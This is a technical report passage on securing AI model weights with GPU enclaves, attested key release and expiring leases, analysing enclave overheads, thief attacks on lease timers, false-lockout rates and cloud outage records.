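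Devices that start without a network cannot request a key from a broker. In *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs*, the distributor burns a secret into the device's fuses, and software in the enclave derives the model's key from it. The device can then decrypt the model without contacting anyone, so the owner cannot later stop it by refusing a key request. The design adds 22% overhead compared with a program adapted by hand for the enclave.

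### An approved program can still leak the weights

A measurement identifies a program but does not show that the program is safe. Siddique points out that if the approved program can export the weights, an attested copy can too. The broker would correctly release the key, and the operator could then export the weights unencrypted. A bug that lets an attacker run code inside the enclave could also expose the weights.

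Administrators' tools can provide another way in. Schambach and colleagues note that a Kubernetes administrator can use a standard command to enter a running enclave virtual machine with full privileges. In their design, the broker attests the application as well as the virtual machine and gives the key only to the application. They also disable the functions for copying the application's memory. In NVIDIA's architecture, the model provider disables interactive administration in the program's image, and any emergency access requires separate approval.

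Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that every party be able to inspect a program's source code, so that they can find such paths before approving it. The parties also need to know that the finished program matches the source, because an intruder on the build computer could add an export function that isn't in the source. A reproducible build lets each party check this by compiling the source independently and getting exactly the same file. The program should also include as little third-party software as possible.

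The broker has to stop approving a program when someone finds a flaw in it. If the owner fixes the program but leaves the old version's measurement on the broker's approved list, an attacker can run the old version, get the key from the broker and exploit the flaw. The broker should also refuse enclaves in debug mode, because the operator can watch what happens inside them.

### How much enclaves slow a model down

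Researchers have measured slowdowns from enclave mode ranging from almost nothing to well over a third. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested the H100 on Google's cloud. Schambach and colleagues tested the H200, Asad and Grunseid the B200, and NVIDIA the B300. All four studies used Intel TDX and ran the same models with enclave mode on and off.

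| GPU | Model and workload | Effect of enclave mode |
|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B, 10 requests a second | 15% less output; first token 22% later |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, 5 requests a second | 17% less output; first token 28% later |
| One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, 128 tokens in and out, batches of 1 to 64 | Time between tokens 35–74% longer, with the smallest effect in large batches |
| One B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard software | 34–39% less output |
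| One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched software, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out | Less than 1% difference |
| Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out, 32 requests at once | About 1.5% less output on four, 3% on eight |
| B300 system | Qwen3.5-397B, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1–7.5% less output |

Wang and colleagues give the H100 throughput gaps as 17.7% and 21.1%, because they divide by the lower, enclave-mode figure. They suggest initially reserving 15–25% extra capacity for similar systems. The larger model also reached its maximum throughput with fewer simultaneous requests in enclave mode.

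Asad and Grunseid, of the company Confidential.ai, trace most of the slowdown to communication between the processor and the GPU, since the GPU does its arithmetic at almost full speed. Each command to the GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in enclave mode. One program they tested issued about 185 commands per step of text generation, which adds about 2.2 milliseconds to a step that otherwise takes 4.5. Bundling the commands removes most of this delay. Much of the 34–39% loss with standard software came from the GPU waiting while each new token was copied back to the processor, and a software patch fixed that.

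Training is harder to speed up, because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10–13% on eight B200s.

Loading is much slower too. In one of their tests, data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second in enclave mode and 51.6 without it. If eight GPUs share a terabyte of weights, each loads 125 gigabytes, which takes about 36 seconds at the slower speed instead of 2.4. The delay hardly matters for a host that loads a model once a week. For services that keep switching models, *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) found 45–70% higher throughput without the enclave.

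### Who uses enclaves to protect weights

In 2024 RAND did not consider GPU enclaves ready for production, but by 2026 companies were selling services based on them. Many of these services are meant to protect users' data. The AI developer Cohere added enclaves to its Model Vault service on September 16, 2026, so that neither Cohere nor the cloud company can read customers' prompts, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026). The software company GitLab offers coding assistants that run in enclaves to keep customers' source code private (GitLab, 2026).

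Protecting weights from the operator takes the same hardware, but the model owner must control the key's release. In March 2026, Corvex began offering early access to a product for this, which lets developers run models on other companies' GPUs and sends the key using a method designed to resist quantum computers. OPAQUE's standard is still a developer preview. The cloud company CoreWeave has announced plans to protect customers' models and data while they are in use on NVIDIA's newer Rubin GPUs, starting with selected servers.

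## Stopping the model and wiping the key when contact is lost

In lockout designs, the owner keeps sending the host permission to run, and the host stops when that permission expires. The host therefore stops even if a thief unplugs the network cable, whereas an order to stop would never reach it.

Stopping the model and wiping the key when contact is lost also works before anyone has noticed the theft. In Perlman's example of a spy ship that an enemy might capture, somebody destroys the contents of the ship's working memory and tells a remote key service to lock the matching key. Unlocking it then takes something extraordinary, such as a personal visit by a high-ranking official. Both steps need a person who learns of the capture in time. A timer that runs out when contact is lost needs no such person, but a broken antenna can also set it off, so it will sometimes lock out a legitimate operator.

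### Permission that runs out by itself

A lease is permission that expires unless renewed. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed using leases to keep copies of shared files up to date. In its example, a workstation fetches a program file from a server with a 10-second lease. During those 10 seconds, the server will not change the file without the workstation's approval. If the workstation has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for the lease to expire. It can then change the file without approval, because a workstation with an expired lease must check with the server before using the file again.

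A broker can lease the use of a model's weights in the same way. Once the lease has expired, the owner can conclude that the host has stopped, even if nobody can reach it. Three quantities matter:

- L, the validity, is how long one lease lasts.
- R, the renewal interval, is how long the host waits after one renewal before requesting the next.
- E, the clock error, is the most that the host's clock can fall behind during one lease.

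A lease also takes time to arrive. Gray and Cheriton therefore calculate how long a client can really use it as follows, with zero as the minimum:

usable time = lease term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

The host cannot measure how long the broker's reply took to arrive, but it can allow for the delay by starting its timer when it sends the request, since the broker cannot have signed the reply before then. If the timer started when the reply arrived, a thief could hold back the last renewal until the old lease had almost expired, and so nearly double how long the model keeps running after contact is lost.

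A slow clock on the host is dangerous because the host keeps serving after the lease has expired on the broker's clock. A fast clock only makes the host stop early. Gray and Cheriton note that if the server states the term as a duration, the clocks need only a known limit on their drift and don't have to show the same time. For example, a clock that loses 100 microseconds every second falls 8.64 seconds behind in 24 hours.

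Leases also work after a server crash, because the server only has to store the longest term it granted and wait that long. If a broker loses all its records, the owner can still be sure that every lease has ended once L plus the clock error has passed.

Gray and Cheriton assume that machines may crash or lose contact but otherwise follow the rules, and that clocks work. A hostile operator may break the rules and tamper with the clock. A timer that protects a model therefore has to run inside the enclave, and the broker has to sign each renewal.

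### From active to wiped

A renewal can reuse most of the steps of the original key release.

1. The program in the enclave generates a nonce, notes the reading of its clock and sends the broker a request containing the nonce.
2. The broker replies with a nonce of its own, and the program returns fresh attestation evidence that includes it.
3. The broker checks the evidence and whether the owner has withdrawn permission.
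4. The broker signs a renewal containing the program's nonce and the term L.
5. The program checks the signature and the nonce, then sets the lease to end L after the clock reading from step 1.

Each renewal repeats the attestation, so removing a flawed program's measurement from the broker's list also stops the hosts already running that program, within about L.

Between renewals, the host is in one of four states. G is an optional grace period between stopping the model and erasing it.

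| State | When it begins | What the program does | What memory contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | A valid renewal arrives | Serves users; requests a new renewal after R | Readable weights, the lease's end time and perhaps the data key |
| Overdue | A renewal attempt fails | Keeps serving, retries and warns the operator | The same |
| Suspended | The lease reaches its end time | Stops serving but keeps requesting a renewal | The same |
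| Wiped | G runs out, or a signed order to wipe arrives | Overwrites the data key, the weights and all working copies | The program itself, which contains no secrets |

An overdue or suspended host becomes active again as soon as a valid renewal arrives. A wiped host has to go through a complete key release and load the weights again. The encrypted file can stay on its disk throughout.

The wipe has to include the decrypted weights, because a thief who can read them doesn't need the key. A data-centre GPU can write more than a terabyte a second to its own memory, so eight GPUs that share a terabyte of weights can overwrite them in well under a second. The program can erase the data key as soon as it has decrypted the weights, and request it from the broker again at the next restart.

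If the broker still has the wrapping key, the grace period saves the operator little more than the time to reload the model. The grace period matters more when a wipe is permanent, for example on a field device that holds the only key to data its user has added. Perlman criticises an earlier backup scheme in which the key service discarded old keys on a fixed timetable, because an organisation whose system was down for longer than the timetable allowed, perhaps after a natural disaster, would have lost all its data. For files that users delete on demand, Perlman lets the customer's system decide when the service may discard a key.

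### How long a cut-off host can go on serving

Suppose the host requests a renewal at time 0, receives it, and then loses contact before it can renew again. It can serve until its own clock has advanced by L, which takes at most L + E of real time. With a grace period of G, the weights stay in memory for up to L + G + E.

The thief usually gets slightly less, because some of the lease has already passed when the connection breaks. If renewals had been succeeding on schedule, the last one is at most R old, so the time left is between L − R and L, ignoring clock error.

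With L = 24 hours and R = 1 hour, a disconnected host keeps serving for 23 to 24 hours, or 23.5 on average if the connection fails at a random moment. The 8.64 seconds of clock error are negligible. A two-hour grace period would keep the weights in memory for up to 26 hours.

The same host attempts a renewal every hour from hour 1 to hour 23. An attempt at hour 24 is too late because the lease ends then. The host can therefore miss 22 renewals in a row and keep serving if the 23rd succeeds. In general, a host gets L/R − 1 attempts when R divides L evenly, and only one has to succeed. An overdue host can also retry every few minutes, which helps if the network works only intermittently.

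The best length for a lease depends on its purpose. For shared files, Gray and Cheriton found that 10-second leases removed 90% of the traffic needed to keep unshared copies up to date, and that longer leases added little. Traffic doesn't constrain the choice for models, since a thousand hosts that renew hourly send the broker only one request every 3.6 seconds. The owner has to weigh the extra hours a longer lease would give a thief against the additional outages that would cause lockouts under a shorter one.

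### Acting on silence at the broker or on the host

The broker can cut off a host that loses contact. It records when each host last renewed its lease and, after a set number of missed renewals, marks the host as lost and refuses its renewals and key requests until the owner has investigated. If burglars unplug a server on a Saturday night, a broker with hourly renewals and a limit of three misses will cut it off by early Sunday morning, even if nobody discovers the burglary until Monday. This rule doesn't depend on the stolen machine, and the broker doesn't have to wait for the lease to end. But it has no effect on weights already in memory.

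Alternatively, the host can wipe itself when it receives nothing from the broker. This can stop a running machine that the owner cannot reach, such as a captured drone with its battery still connected. It works only while the machine has power and the program is running correctly.

| Theft | Broker cuts off a silent host | Host wipes itself |
|---|---|---|
| Thief copies only the encrypted file | No effect, as the host is not silent; the encryption protects the file | No effect, for the same reason |
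| Thief seizes a machine that is switched off | Stops it from getting the key after a restart | No effect, as the timer is not running |
| Thief seizes a running machine and disconnects it | Stops it only once it restarts | Stops it within L + G + E, unless the thief reads the memory first |
| Hostile operator keeps the machine connected | No effect until the owner withdraws permission | No effect while renewals arrive |
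| Thief copies the readable weights | No effect | No effect on the copy |
| Thief copies the data key and the encrypted file | No effect | No effect on the copy |

The two rules protect a seized machine in different cases, so an owner worried about seizure needs both. Neither helps once the weights have been copied off the machine in readable form. Sending one copy over a ten-gigabit link takes 13 minutes, so a thief who can read the memory could send about a hundred copies before a 24-hour lease ends.

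### The Weight Custody Manifest's renewal rule

OPAQUE's standard makes the host responsible for wiping its own key. According to Siddique's article for the Agentic AI Foundation, a program that fails to renew its authorisation at the set interval has to stop serving and wipe its key, so the grace period is zero. According to Help Net Security, a model's builder can also withdraw access later if the agreed conditions change.

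Siddique leaves it to the people who deploy the model to connect the renewal rule to the serving loop and to a suitable source of time. The serving loop is the part of the program that takes requests and produces answers. If only a separate process checks the lease, the model keeps answering after that process crashes, which means the system has failed open. A safer loop checks the lease before every request, and preferably before every batch of new words, and stops if it cannot get a valid result.

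Siddique also warns that a state change in OPAQUE's reference software, which is written in Python, does not prove that the software has wiped the key from memory. The software may change a record from "active" to "lapsed" and drop its reference to the key. Python then treats that memory as free, but the old bytes can remain there until something else overwrites them. Libraries may also have made other copies, and the weights are in the GPU's memory, which the Python record does not control.

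OPAQUE's tests offer little reassurance on this point. Help Net Security reports 32 tests at the first level, 37 at the second, 12 at the third and 10 at the fourth. If the levels follow the order in which Siddique lists the subjects, only 12 of the 91 tests concern custody while the model runs, and they all check the protocol's logic. A better test would let a lease lapse on the intended hardware, then search the processor's and the GPU's memory for the key and known sections of the weights. The owner would have to do this in a laboratory with a dummy model, because an enclave in normal operation blocks such searches.

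### How a thief can keep an expired lease alive

**Setting the clock back.** On a rented server, the operator can usually change the date a virtual machine receives. If the program compares that date with the lease's end date, an operator who sets it back by an hour every hour can keep the lease valid forever. The program should instead measure elapsed time with a counter that only moves forward. The operator must not be able to change the counter's speed either, because at half speed a 24-hour lease lasts 48 hours. Intel TDX and newer AMD processors can give an enclave a cycle counter the hypervisor cannot alter.

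Where possible, the key service should keep track of time, because its clock is out of the thief's reach. In Perlman's design, the service destroys the keys to expired files, so neither setting back the file system's clock nor restarting the service with an old date makes those files readable again.

A thief might record Monday's renewal and replay it to the host on Tuesday. The program rejects it because it contains Monday's nonce. Collecting renewals in advance doesn't help either, since each lease runs from the time of its own request.

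Nonces require a connection in both directions, which some isolated sites do not have. Gray and Cheriton describe a one-way method for widely shared files, in which the server periodically broadcasts an extension of every lease except those on files it wants to change. A broker could similarly broadcast a signed list of the deployments that may continue. But if the owner takes three days to discover a theft, the thief can record 72 hourly broadcasts that include the stolen host. If the host accepts any broadcast with a higher number than the last and grants 24 hours from its arrival, the thief can play one a day and run the model for 72 days. To prevent this, the program has to calculate each lease's end from when the broadcast was sent, so it needs a trustworthy clock.

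The operator of a rented server can pause a virtual machine and resume it later. If the machine's clock stops during the pause, a thief can use one hour of a 24-hour lease now and the remaining 23 next month. A counter that keeps running during pauses prevents this if the program checks it before doing more work. But a paused program cannot wipe anything, so the weights stay in protected memory as long as the machine has power, and the thief has that long to attack the hardware.

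**Restoring an old copy.** On an ordinary virtual machine, the operator can save the entire memory while the lease is valid and load it again after the wipe, which restores the key and the weights. Only the enclave's memory protection prevents this, so the lease depends on the enclave. Some enclaves can also move a running virtual machine to another server, and the owner should forbid this in the release policy unless it is necessary.

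If the program saves its lease to disk so that it can resume after a restart, the operator can bring back an old lease by restoring last week's copy of the disk. The simplest fix is to keep the lease off the disk and have the program contact the broker after every restart.

**Cutting the power before the wipe.** A thief who cuts the power also stops the timer. If the key and the weights were only in ordinary working memory, they fade without power, although a thief who cools the memory chips may be able to read them first. Copies on disk remain, and a sudden power cut skips the clean-up that NVIDIA's architecture requires at shutdown. If the program keeps weights on encrypted storage, the key to that storage should therefore exist only in memory. Perlman prefers to keep a file system's working keys in a tamper-resistant coprocessor that erases them if someone tampers with it or moves it.

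**Keeping the heartbeat going.** Leases are weakest against a thief who never disconnects the machine. A hostile operator can leave the network cable in place while attacking the enclave, and burglars might move a server on battery power with a mobile connection. Attestation prevents another machine from sending the heartbeats, but here the genuine machine is sending them. The broker could require renewals to come through a particular network, or ask a trusted person on the site to approve one every week, but a hostile operator controls the network and may employ the person.

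The owner then has to detect the theft in some other way and withdraw permission. If that takes D hours, the model can keep running for up to D + L + E. With a delay of three days and a 24-hour lease, that is about 96 hours. Cutting the lease to one hour reduces the total only to about 73 hours, so in this case faster detection would help more than a shorter lease. The broker can also send a signed order to wipe at once, and although the thief may block it, the lease still runs out.

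### Earlier systems with expiring keys

Research on expiring keys long predates interest in locking AI models. In 2005, Perlman proposed the ephemerizer, an outside key service that keeps expired data unreadable even if a thief later steals everything on a user's disk, including the user's long-term keys.

In Perlman's file-system version, the service publishes one public key for each expiry date. Covering 30 years takes only about 10,000 keys, which all customers can share. The file system has to contact the service only when it starts up. It masks its encrypted key with a random value before sending it, so the service can decrypt the masked version without having access to the key itself. The file system then removes the mask.

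This privacy would be a disadvantage for a model owner. The service does not check who is asking it to use a key with an expiry date, so a thief who also has the file system's own secret can use the service until the key expires. Perlman also states that the design does not prevent users from copying decrypted data. Nair, Dashti and colleagues noted that existing schemes could not check the integrity of the system using the data, and reported an exploitable vulnerability in one version. A broker that requires attestation performs this integrity check.

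Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues designed *Vanish* (2009) to work without a key service. They argued that users might not trust one, citing the encrypted email service Hushmail, which had given readable messages to the US government. Vanish encrypts a message under a random key, splits the key into shares and scatters them over a public peer-to-peer network. The shares disappear as computers leave the network and the remaining ones clear out old data. The main version of Vanish used the file-sharing network Vuze, which had more than a million computers. On Vuze, a message became unreadable after about eight hours unless the user extended the period.

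Like a lockout triggered by lost contact, this method needs no delete command, and it works even if the machine storing the message is offline. Geambasu and colleagues also assumed that users would rather lose a message early than have an unauthorized person read it. An owner who keeps a safe master copy of a model can make the same choice.

Vanish's designers expected an attacker to become interested in a message only after it had expired. To be able to read any message later, an attacker would have to attack all users all the time, which the designers considered too expensive. In September 2009, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin showed that they could break the system, as *New digital security program doesn't protect as promised* (2009) reported. The attack appears in *Defeating Vanish with Low-Cost Sybil Attacks Against Large DHTs* (2009), which Wolchok and colleagues presented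 at a conference in early 2010. In a Sybil attack, one attacker joins a network under many false identities. The other computers then pass stored data to the attacker, who can save the key shares before they expire.

*Unvanish* (Hofmann, Rossbach and colleagues, 2009) compared Vanish with the self-destructing recordings in the television series *Mission Impossible*, which somebody could overhear or record before they were gone. Strangers must likewise be kept from copying an expiring model key while it is valid, and a hardware security module at the broker is much better at preventing this than a network anyone can join.

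The University of Washington team behind Vanish responded within weeks with defences for Vuze that it said made the attack about a hundred times harder. The team then moved away from relying on one public network. Its project page describes new designs that use servers in different places and split the key in several layers. *New Directions for Self-Destructing Data Systems* (Geambasu, Kohno and colleagues, 2011) presented an extensible framework called Cascade, which still avoids depending on any single trusted party.

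*Keypad* (2011), by several of the same researchers, addresses a problem closer to that of a seized machine. It is a file system for laptops and USB sticks that encrypts files on the device but keeps their keys on a remote server, which logs each key request. After a theft, the owner can see which files someone has opened and tell the server to refuse further requests. If the thief disconnects the laptop, files whose keys are not already in memory stay locked. Most of a laptop's data is still encrypted when it is stolen because the user has only a few files open at once, but a running model normally has all its weights decrypted in memory.

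## False lockouts when the network or the key service fails

When a lease lapses, the model stops, whether a thief unplugged the network cable or a construction crew dug through it. The second case is a false lockout, in which a legitimate operator loses the model although nobody has stolen anything. How often false lockouts happen depends mostly on how long outages last, and a single failure at the broker can lock out every customer at once.

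### Why a host cannot tell a theft from an outage

When a host gets no reply from the broker, the host may have been stolen, its network may be down, or the broker may have crashed or be very slow. The missing reply alone does not distinguish between these cases.

Computer scientists have studied this problem in groups of machines that need to notice when one of them crashes. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) describes failure detectors, the software that watches for crashes, by two properties. A detector is complete if it eventually flags every crashed machine, and accurate if it does not flag machines that still work. No detector can guarantee both in an asynchronous network, where a message can take any length of time to arrive.

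Suppose the broker crashes at noon. A complete detector on the host must eventually suspect it, say at 4 p.m. Now suppose the broker keeps working, but the network holds up all its messages from noon until 5 p.m. Until 4 p.m. the host receives exactly what it received in the first case, so it wrongly suspects the broker. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because the network might hold up the messages even longer. Chandra and Toueg show that a complete detector can't even guarantee that it will eventually stop suspecting at least one working machine, a much weaker requirement that allows endless mistakes about the others. If it could, the machines could reach agreement under conditions where earlier researchers had proved agreement impossible.

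A lockout design is complete if it stops every host that a thief has disconnected, and accurate if it never stops a legitimate one. A timer on the host makes the design complete but not accurate, so it can also lock out legitimate hosts.

Real networks deliver most messages quickly, so a detector can do better in practice. Chandra and Toueg describe one that waits longer before suspecting a machine after each false suspicion of that machine. If delays have any upper limit, even an unknown one, the false alarms eventually stop. A lockout timer should not copy this rule, because a thief who could reach the cable would interrupt it a few times in the weeks before the theft, and the host would then allow a longer silence when it was stolen.

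### How often a lease would lapse by mistake

With validity L and renewal interval R, a host has between L − R and L left on its lease when contact breaks. Call the lower figure its margin. If outages occur λ times a year and D is the length of one outage, then in the worst case:

false lockouts per year ≈ λ × P(D > L − R)

The formula assumes that the host manages to renew between one outage and the next.

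In an illustrative case, a site has six outages a year, averaging two hours each, and the owner is choosing between margins of 4 and 24 hours. With hourly renewals, those margins correspond to leases of 5 and 25 hours.

The number of false lockouts depends on how outage lengths are distributed as well as on their average, because the rare long outages cause the lockouts. Under an exponential distribution, long outages are very rare. If the average is two hours, the chance that an outage lasts longer than m hours is e^(−m/2). For 4 hours that is 13.5%, so six outages a year give 0.81 lockouts. A Pareto distribution has a "heavy tail", meaning that a few outages last far longer than the rest. With the same average and a minimum of half an hour, the chance is (0.5/m)^(4/3). For 4 hours that is 1/16, so six outages a year give 0.375 lockouts.

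| Margin | Exponential durations | Pareto durations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.81 a year, or one every 15 months | 0.375 a year, or one every 2 years and 8 months |
| 24 hours | 0.00004 a year, or one every 27,000 years | 0.034 a year, or one every 29 years |

With the longer margin, the two answers differ by a factor of about 930. An owner who accepts one false lockout per site per century needs a margin of 13 hours in the exponential case and 61 hours in the Pareto case. A year or two of outage records would not show which case applies, because the long outages may not have happened yet.

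The distribution of outage lengths also affects how likely a long silence is to mean theft. Suppose thieves seize and disconnect a given host once in 1,000 years on average. After 24 hours of silence, the probability of theft is about 96% if outage lengths are exponential, but only about 3% if they follow a Pareto distribution. In the Pareto case, an owner who wipes every host after a day of silence will nearly always wipe one that hasn't been stolen.

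### One broker failure and 1,000 sites

If an owner has 1,000 such sites with a 24-hour margin and Pareto outages, about 34 of them will suffer a false lockout each year. These lockouts will mostly happen one at a time, roughly every 11 days, so an operator with several sites can move the work elsewhere, but it has nowhere to move the work when the broker fails.

If sites renew the 5-hour lease hourly at evenly spread times, each has between 4 and 5 hours left when the broker fails. All of them keep serving for the first 4 hours. Then about 17 sites stop every minute until none is running after 5 hours. If the broker recovers after 3 hours and 50 minutes, no customer loses the model, but if it recovers after 4 hours and 30 minutes, 500 customers have already lost it.

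A broker that fails for more than 5 hours once a decade adds only 0.1 lockouts a year per site, so an owner who looks only at one site's lockout rate could easily overlook this risk.

### How long cloud services have been down

A tracker run by the company Control Plane recorded 18 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Cloudflare between January and November 10, 2026, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026). Operators publish start and end times for many of the largest failures. The times below come mainly from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* (2025), Google Cloud (2026) and Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026). Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's report on the June 2025 failure, and International Business Times' *Microsoft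 Outage Explained* (2026) gives Microsoft's account of the November 2026 failure.

| Date | What failed | Duration | Cause | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 12, 2025 | Google Cloud's authorisation checks, worldwide | Up to about 2 h 40 min | Blank fields in a policy update | Ventrata |
| October 19–20, 2025 | AWS, Northern Virginia | 14 h 32 min | Automation error that emptied a database's network address record | AWS |
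| February 2–3, 2026 | Azure's managed identities and virtual machines, several regions | About 4 h 44 min | Unspecified platform fault | Microsoft |
| February 7–8, 2026 | Azure, western US | 20 h 26 min | Power failure | Microsoft |
| From March 1, 2026 | AWS, United Arab Emirates and Bahrain | Still out on November 10 | Damage attributed to drone strikes | Financial Express |
| July 15–16, 2026 | Three Google Cloud services, Netherlands | 14 h 55 min | Cooling failure | Google Cloud |
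| October 20, 2026 | Google Cloud, London | 6 h 8 min | Cable fault, after which the generators did not start | Google Cloud |
| November 12–13, 2026 | Microsoft 365, worldwide | 23 h 50 min | Dormant software bug and overload | International Business Times |

All of these except the first lasted longer than 4 hours, and only the Middle Eastern ones lasted longer than 24. The list is not a sound basis for estimating λ or the average in the model above, because operators write long reports about their worst failures and not about a router that was down for ten minutes. It does show that outages lasting most of a day happen several times a year somewhere in the industry, and that at least one lasted eight months.

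The Microsoft 365 failure lasted about 23 hours and 50 minutes. Hosts that renew a 24-hour lease every hour have between 23 and 24 hours left when contact breaks, so a broker failure of that length would have locked out five-sixths of them, or 833 of 1,000.

The AWS outage of October 2025 is the closest real equivalent to a broker failure, because AWS manages its own servers with leases. A management system checks each physical server every few minutes and renews its lease. According to AWS, the checks depended on the database that failed at 11:48 p.m., so the leases began to time out. When the database came back at 2:25 a.m., the management system tried to re-establish leases across the whole fleet. There were so many servers that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each failed attempt went back into the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse" and had no established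 procedure for it. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m. Restoring the leases took three hours, longer than the database fault.

The customers' running programs carried on throughout, because an AWS server without a lease only stops accepting new ones. Leased models would have stopped.

Expired credentials also prolonged the outage in Redshift, AWS's data warehouse service. Machines there could not refresh their credentials in time. Automated software tried to replace them but couldn't, because AWS could not launch new machines. The last affected Redshift customers got their service back at 4:05 a.m. on October 21, more than 25 hours after the database recovered.

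### Permissions that expired by accident

A lease can also run out while the network and the broker are working, if somebody has made a mistake with a date.

At 4:30 a.m. on December 6, 2018, a security certificate expired in software that the equipment maker Ericsson had supplied to the British mobile operator O2. The software failed, affecting all 25 million of O2's direct customers, many of whom lost mobile data. The outage lasted almost 23 hours, according to *O2 network outage* (2019), the investigation report by the communications regulator Ofcom. Finding a fix took about 12 hours. Ericsson had built the certificate into the software, and nobody had told O2 that this was a risk. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps and that its acceptance tests, though robust, were not designed to find such a fault.

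TelecomLead's *Ericsson software glitch affects telecoms in 11 countries* (2018) reported that SoftBank in Japan lost service at 1:39 p.m. local time. That was 4:39 a.m. in Britain, nine minutes after O2's certificate expired. An expiry date written into software takes effect everywhere at once, including on spare equipment that runs the same version. Model leases also depend on certificates that expire. If the broker's signing certificate expires before the hosts have accepted a new one, the hosts will reject genuine renewals.

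VMware made a similar mistake in 2008. Its software lets one physical server run several virtual machines, and on August 12 customers who had installed a recent update found that their virtual machines would not start. VMware's *Current status on ESX/ESXi 3.5 Update 2 issue* (2008) attributes the failure to a time limit that developers had mistakenly left in the released version. The chief executive wrote in a letter, quoted in Strazzere's *August 12, 2008* (2010), that suspended machines also could not resume. Lowe's *Apparent Date/Time Issue With Update 2* (2008) says that machines already running should have been unaffected.

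VMware suggested setting the server's clock back until a patch was ready, but warned that this could break databases and mail servers. A well-designed model lease prevents this workaround, because a thief would use it too. VMware also told customers who wanted a quick way around the check that "there is no licensing backdoor in our code." The owner of a locked-out model would have to tell its customers the same, unless it had prepared another way to recover.

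### How NVIDIA's design handles failures

NVIDIA's reference architecture also fails closed when the key service is unavailable. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* sets out what should happen in each case. Those that matter most for false lockouts are:

- **The key service is down or refuses the request.** The program does not get the key, and the operator receives an error that identifies the key, the request and the policy version.
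- **Attestation data is missing or out of date.** Attestation fails before the key service releases anything.
- **Firmware or software no longer matches.** A routine driver update changes the evidence, so the key service withholds the key until someone has approved the new values.
- **The model provider has disabled the key.** Decryption fails at start-up, and the service must not run on old permission.

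The second and third cases can lock out a legitimate operator even when every network link is working. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* therefore requires the parties to update the approved measurements before changed machines receive production keys. When the program's virtual machine image changes, the parties must also keep the old values so they can roll back.

NVIDIA's *Operations and Failure Handling* describes a "break-glass" procedure for emergencies. The operator may relaunch or replace the virtual machine to restore service, but doesn't get readable keys or a way to log in to the protected program. If the repair changes a measured component, the key service withholds production keys until someone has reviewed, approved and registered the new measurement. An operator who replaces a failed part outside working hours may therefore have to wait for the model provider's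 staff to approve the change. An approval team that works around the clock would shorten the wait, but an impostor could then try to deceive its staff at night too.

NVIDIA also provides for stopping key release in an emergency, for suspect programs and, if necessary, approved ones. Whoever stops it has to record their identity, the reason, what was affected and how the parties will approve recovery.

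All these rules apply when a program asks for its key, which in NVIDIA's design typically happens once, at start-up. A broker failure therefore affects only hosts that restart during it. If each of 1,000 hosts restarts once a month at a random time, a six-hour failure locks out about eight of them, compared with all 1,000 under a 5-hour lease. The number could be higher after a regional power failure, which restarts many hosts together and may also stop the broker. Because running hosts already have their keys, emergency disablement does not stop a stolen host that is still running. Adding leases to this design would give the owner control over running hosts, but would also bring the larger risk of false lockouts.

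### Remedies and what they cost in security

The simplest way to reduce false lockouts is to lengthen the lease. Raising the margin from 4 to 24 hours cuts the illustrative Pareto estimate from 0.375 to 0.034 false lockouts a year, but also lets a thief run a disconnected host for 20 more hours. This is a good tradeoff for a server in a guarded building but a poor one for a machine that a thief could carry away.

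Several brokers in different places can keep renewals going when one fails. Each must be able to sign renewals and, if hosts are to restart, unwrap data keys. This gives a thief more places to attack and leaves more copies for the owner to find when destroying a key. The brokers also need matching records of which hosts have permission. During the AWS failure, copies of customers' databases in other regions kept responding to requests, but updates to and from Northern Virginia were delayed. With a similar delay, a broker might not receive the owner's withdrawal of a stolen host's permission and would renew that permission. The owner can set brokers to stop renewing after they have lost contact with each other for too long, but that brings back some of the false lockouts.

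Extra copies do not help against a fault they share. In June 2025, Google's authorisation service ran separately in each region, but a faulty policy reached every region within seconds and crashed the service in all of them, according to the report that Ventrata reposted. At the London site in October 2026, two redundant controllers were supposed to start the generators. Google Cloud found that both ran identical logic and read the same misplaced sensors, so both registered the mains supply as healthy. Customers' work then moved to neighbouring zones and overloaded them. An owner would do better with brokers that run different software, receive changes at different times and can each carry the full load.

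A host that uses a quorum of authorisers keeps running if enough of them sign, for example three out of five. If each is unavailable 1% of the time and they fail independently, at least three are down together for about five minutes a year, compared with 88 hours for a single authoriser. Two dishonest authorisers cannot keep a stolen host running. However, the owner has to persuade three to refuse before a stolen host will stop, which takes longer than ordering one to. Lowering the threshold makes false lockouts rarer but also makes theft easier.

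If the host has no working network, a person can carry the permission to it. The host displays its request and attestation evidence as a code or writes them to a drive. A courier takes the code or drive to a place with a connection, gets the broker's signature and brings it back. Since the lease runs from the time of the request, a six-hour round trip leaves 18 hours of a 24-hour lease. The method's security depends on the people involved, because a thief can bribe the courier or impersonate the operator. A drive can also carry malicious software into an isolated site.

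Suspending the model before erasing it makes most mistakes reversible. Chandra and Toueg contrast their approach with Isis, an early toolkit for fault-tolerant systems. When Isis wrongly classified a working machine as failed, it forced that machine out of the system, so its time limits had to be close to the longest delays it might face. A system that can reverse such mistakes can set its limits closer to the average delay. In the same way, an owner could suspend a host after a margin of 4 hours and wipe it only after 61 hours of silence. In the Pareto example, each site would then have a suspension every 2 years and 8 months but a false wipe only once a century. The drawback is that readable weights stay in a stolen machine's memory for up to two and a half days, during which the thief can attack the hardware.

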